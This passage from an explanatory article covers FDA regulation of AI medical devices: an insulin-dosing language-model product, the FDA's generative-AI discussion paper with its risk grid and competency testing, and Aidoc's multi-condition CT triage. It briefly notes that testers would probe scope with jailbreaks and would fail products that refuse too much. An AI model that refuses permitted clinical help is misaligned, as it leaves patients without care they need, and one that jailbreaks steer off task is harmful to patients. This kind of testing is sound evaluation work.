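With this design, a jailbreak that gets the model to talk about something else should not change the dosing formula. But the model can pass on a wrong number. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the formula calculates the dose for 150. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, identifies extracting facts from conversation as the most dangerous step. The doctor's maximum dose limits the harm from an error, though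 a dose below the maximum can still be too high for a patient whose glucose is low.

#### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

*Generative AI* produces new content, such as text or images, instead of choosing from a fixed list of results. UpDoc may be the first generative AI device the FDA has authorised, but accounts conflict. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for what it describes as the first medical-device software with patient-facing language models. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model, and Innolitics could not tell at the time whether the announcement was about the same version.

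The FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices in August. A spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. Both statements could be true if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator and does not count the conversation around it. Nobody appears to have announced a newer authorisation by early December 2026.

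Some generative products can reach patients without authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from the usual authorisation requirement while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

### How the FDA might test generative devices

The August paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments and is not guidance. The agency did not address whether it would need new legal powers for these ideas. By the October deadline, it had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

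One proposal is to test the finished product as patients or doctors would use it. Many makers build on a *foundation model*, a large model that can be adapted to different tasks and often comes from another company. The law firm WSGR says a good score for the foundation model alone is unlikely to be enough, because prompts, guardrails, the interface and the clinic's workflow all affect performance. This is especially relevant to whether a product keeps to its task, since the same model could give a diagnosis in a bare chat window but decline to give one in a well-filtered product.

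#### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a heart-disease risk score
- directing someone to do something
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- taking action with full autonomy

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

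| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The more independently a function operates and the more harm it could do, the more evidence its maker would need. Like the UK workshop's participants, the FDA puts little weight on disclaimers. Even if a product adds "talk to your doctor", the FDA considers its advice just as directive. It would also judge whole conversations, since one that starts with general information can gradually turn into instructions. A company that designed Nu to explain a blood result could therefore still have to show that Nu does not recommend a treatment ten messages later.

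Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not help a developer determine whether a function is a medical device. The FDA has also not specified how much testing each part of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the agency's existing risk classes.

#### Examining software like a doctor

An open-ended conversation has far too many versions to test individually. If a patient could send just 20 different messages at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would have about ten trillion (20¹⁰) versions. Medical schools have a similar problem, since no exam can include every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA is therefore considering a *competency-based approach*, which would assess a product's abilities roughly the way medicine assesses doctors.

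*Benchmarking* would come first and would use standard tests of ten competencies. Testers would check scope by trying jailbreaks, emotional manipulation and conversations that slowly change the subject. A product would also fail if it refused too much, which addresses the overdose problem in Weissman and colleagues' experiment. Testers would check consistency by repeating the same input, rephrasing it, changing the order of the facts and holding long conversations. Other tests would check whether the product recognises an emergency and whether its answers show false confidence.

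*Clinical confirmation* would follow. Its methods range from running the product on past patients' data to a prospective trial. *Shadow deployment* falls between these two, with the product processing real cases in a clinic while the staff treating the patients do not see its output.

Doctors' exams work partly because people who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier versions of it. However, a model may calculate a difficult dose correctly and then make a mistake when the same facts are given in a different order. The consistency tests should reveal some of these failures, but no one has set a passing score. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises the FDA for discussing risk and testing without explaining how a maker should set acceptance criteria for a product whose answers vary.

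The FDA also has to choose whom to compare a product with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two options, the consensus of a qualified panel and the performance of a median clinician. A product that only matches the median clinician could be worse than many patients' own doctors. It could still help people who would otherwise wait months for an appointment, and the agency asks whether to sometimes compare a product with the care patients would get without it. The choice resembles the dispute over which human driver to compare a Waymo with.

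#### More monitoring, less testing beforehand?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says the change would save money for companies like its clients.

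Monitoring is particularly useful when the foundation model can change. The supplier might update it without the device maker asking, which could change the product's answers overnight. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to detect this. A contract that keeps the maker on one version until it has tested the next would prevent many unexpected changes.

But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it, and some failures take a long time to appear. A wrong insulin dose may produce symptoms within hours, whereas false reassurance about an early cancer may go unnoticed for years. The case for less testing beforehand is therefore much stronger when harm is mild and quickly visible.

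It also depends on somebody doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but, in her experience, don't always do so. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers' groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. Developers can test and change the model, which a single clinic usually can't, but only the clinic can see how its staff use the product.

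### Eleven conditions on one scan

Medical imaging programs can cover several conditions in a more controlled way. On 7 January 2026, the FDA cleared a program from the Israeli company Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent conditions, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and an injured spleen (FDA, 2026). It flags suspicious scans so that radiologists can read them sooner.

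Aidoc adapted the program from a foundation model, but its output is as limited as an eye test's. The program flags each suspected condition and produces a small preview image marked as not for diagnosis. It can't write a treatment plan, so it doesn't need to be instructed not to. The algorithm is also locked. Aidoc's earlier program, which also used a foundation model, looked only for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

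Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* combines the 11 conditions with three that the FDA had cleared before. The company reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98%, with about a tenth as many false alerts as earlier single-purpose tools. This suggests that breadth need not reduce accuracy, though the page does not name the earlier tools or give their results. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* describes the study behind the clearance as a retrospective study of scans from six American sites, so the study did not measure whether patients got treatment sooner.

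#### False alarms add up

A program that looks for 11 conditions has 11 chances to raise a false alarm on each scan. If specificity is 98% for each condition and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag on a scan with none of the conditions is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. If 100 of 1,000 scans show one of the conditions, the program would correctly flag about 97 and falsely flag about 180. Only about a third of flagged cases would then belong at the top of the list, whereas Aidoc says that a flagged case most likely belongs there. The real proportion is probably higher, because false flags tend to cluster on the same confusing scans.

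The calculation also shows why testers should examine the combined result. According to Innolitics, the study's target for diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) was a specificity above 80%, and the program achieved 98.5%. If all 11 conditions had only just met that target and their errors were independent, the program would have falsely flagged 91% of scans that showed none of the conditions. It would have been useless for deciding which scans to read first, even though every condition had met its target.

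### Fewer blind spots, more to test

The argument for breadth is that a patient who comes to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain could have any of Aidoc's 11 conditions, and a program that checks only for appendicitis won't flag a blocked bowel. The broader program still does not check for pancreatitis or tumours, but radiologists read every scan, flagged or not. Aidoc told the FDA that the program does not move any scan down the queue. When the queue is busy, though, moving one scan up delays those it overtakes, so a patient with an unlisted emergency could wait longer than before.

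Breadth can also help a system recognise when something falls outside its task. A program that could process only glucose readings would ignore a patient who mentioned chest pain while reporting one. A language model may recognise the emergency and tell the patient to call an ambulance, even though its task is managing insulin. IDx-DR has no such ability, so clinic staff have to ask about symptoms themselves. Strict filters could remove this advantage by deleting the patient's remark before the model processes it.

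The main argument against a broad model is that it is hard to test. Each condition needs enough confirmed cases, and cases of rare conditions are hard to collect. If one scan in 500 shows a condition, researchers have to search about 50,000 scans to find 100 examples. With a shared foundation model, a scanner upgrade that changes the images could also make all 11 results worse at once, whereas separate programs from different makers would probably not all react in the same way. Separate programs from one company may not provide this protection, since Aidoc's single-condition program also came from a foundation model.

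These drawbacks are easier to justify when a system recognises many things but can do very little about them. A false flag from Aidoc's program wastes a radiologist's time, and an unnecessary warning from an insulin assistant may send a patient to hospital needlessly. Letting the same system choose treatments for everything it recognises would require much more evidence, because each mistake could directly harm a patient.

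Aidoc is already developing a program with a less restricted output, called First Read, which would draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that it uses the same underlying architecture as the CT program. The FDA's designation is not a clearance. A radiologist can check a flag by looking for one condition, but a fluent draft may contain an invented finding or leave out a real one. To catch an omission, the radiologist has to read the whole image as carefully as if there were no draft, which would take up much of the time the draft was meant to save.
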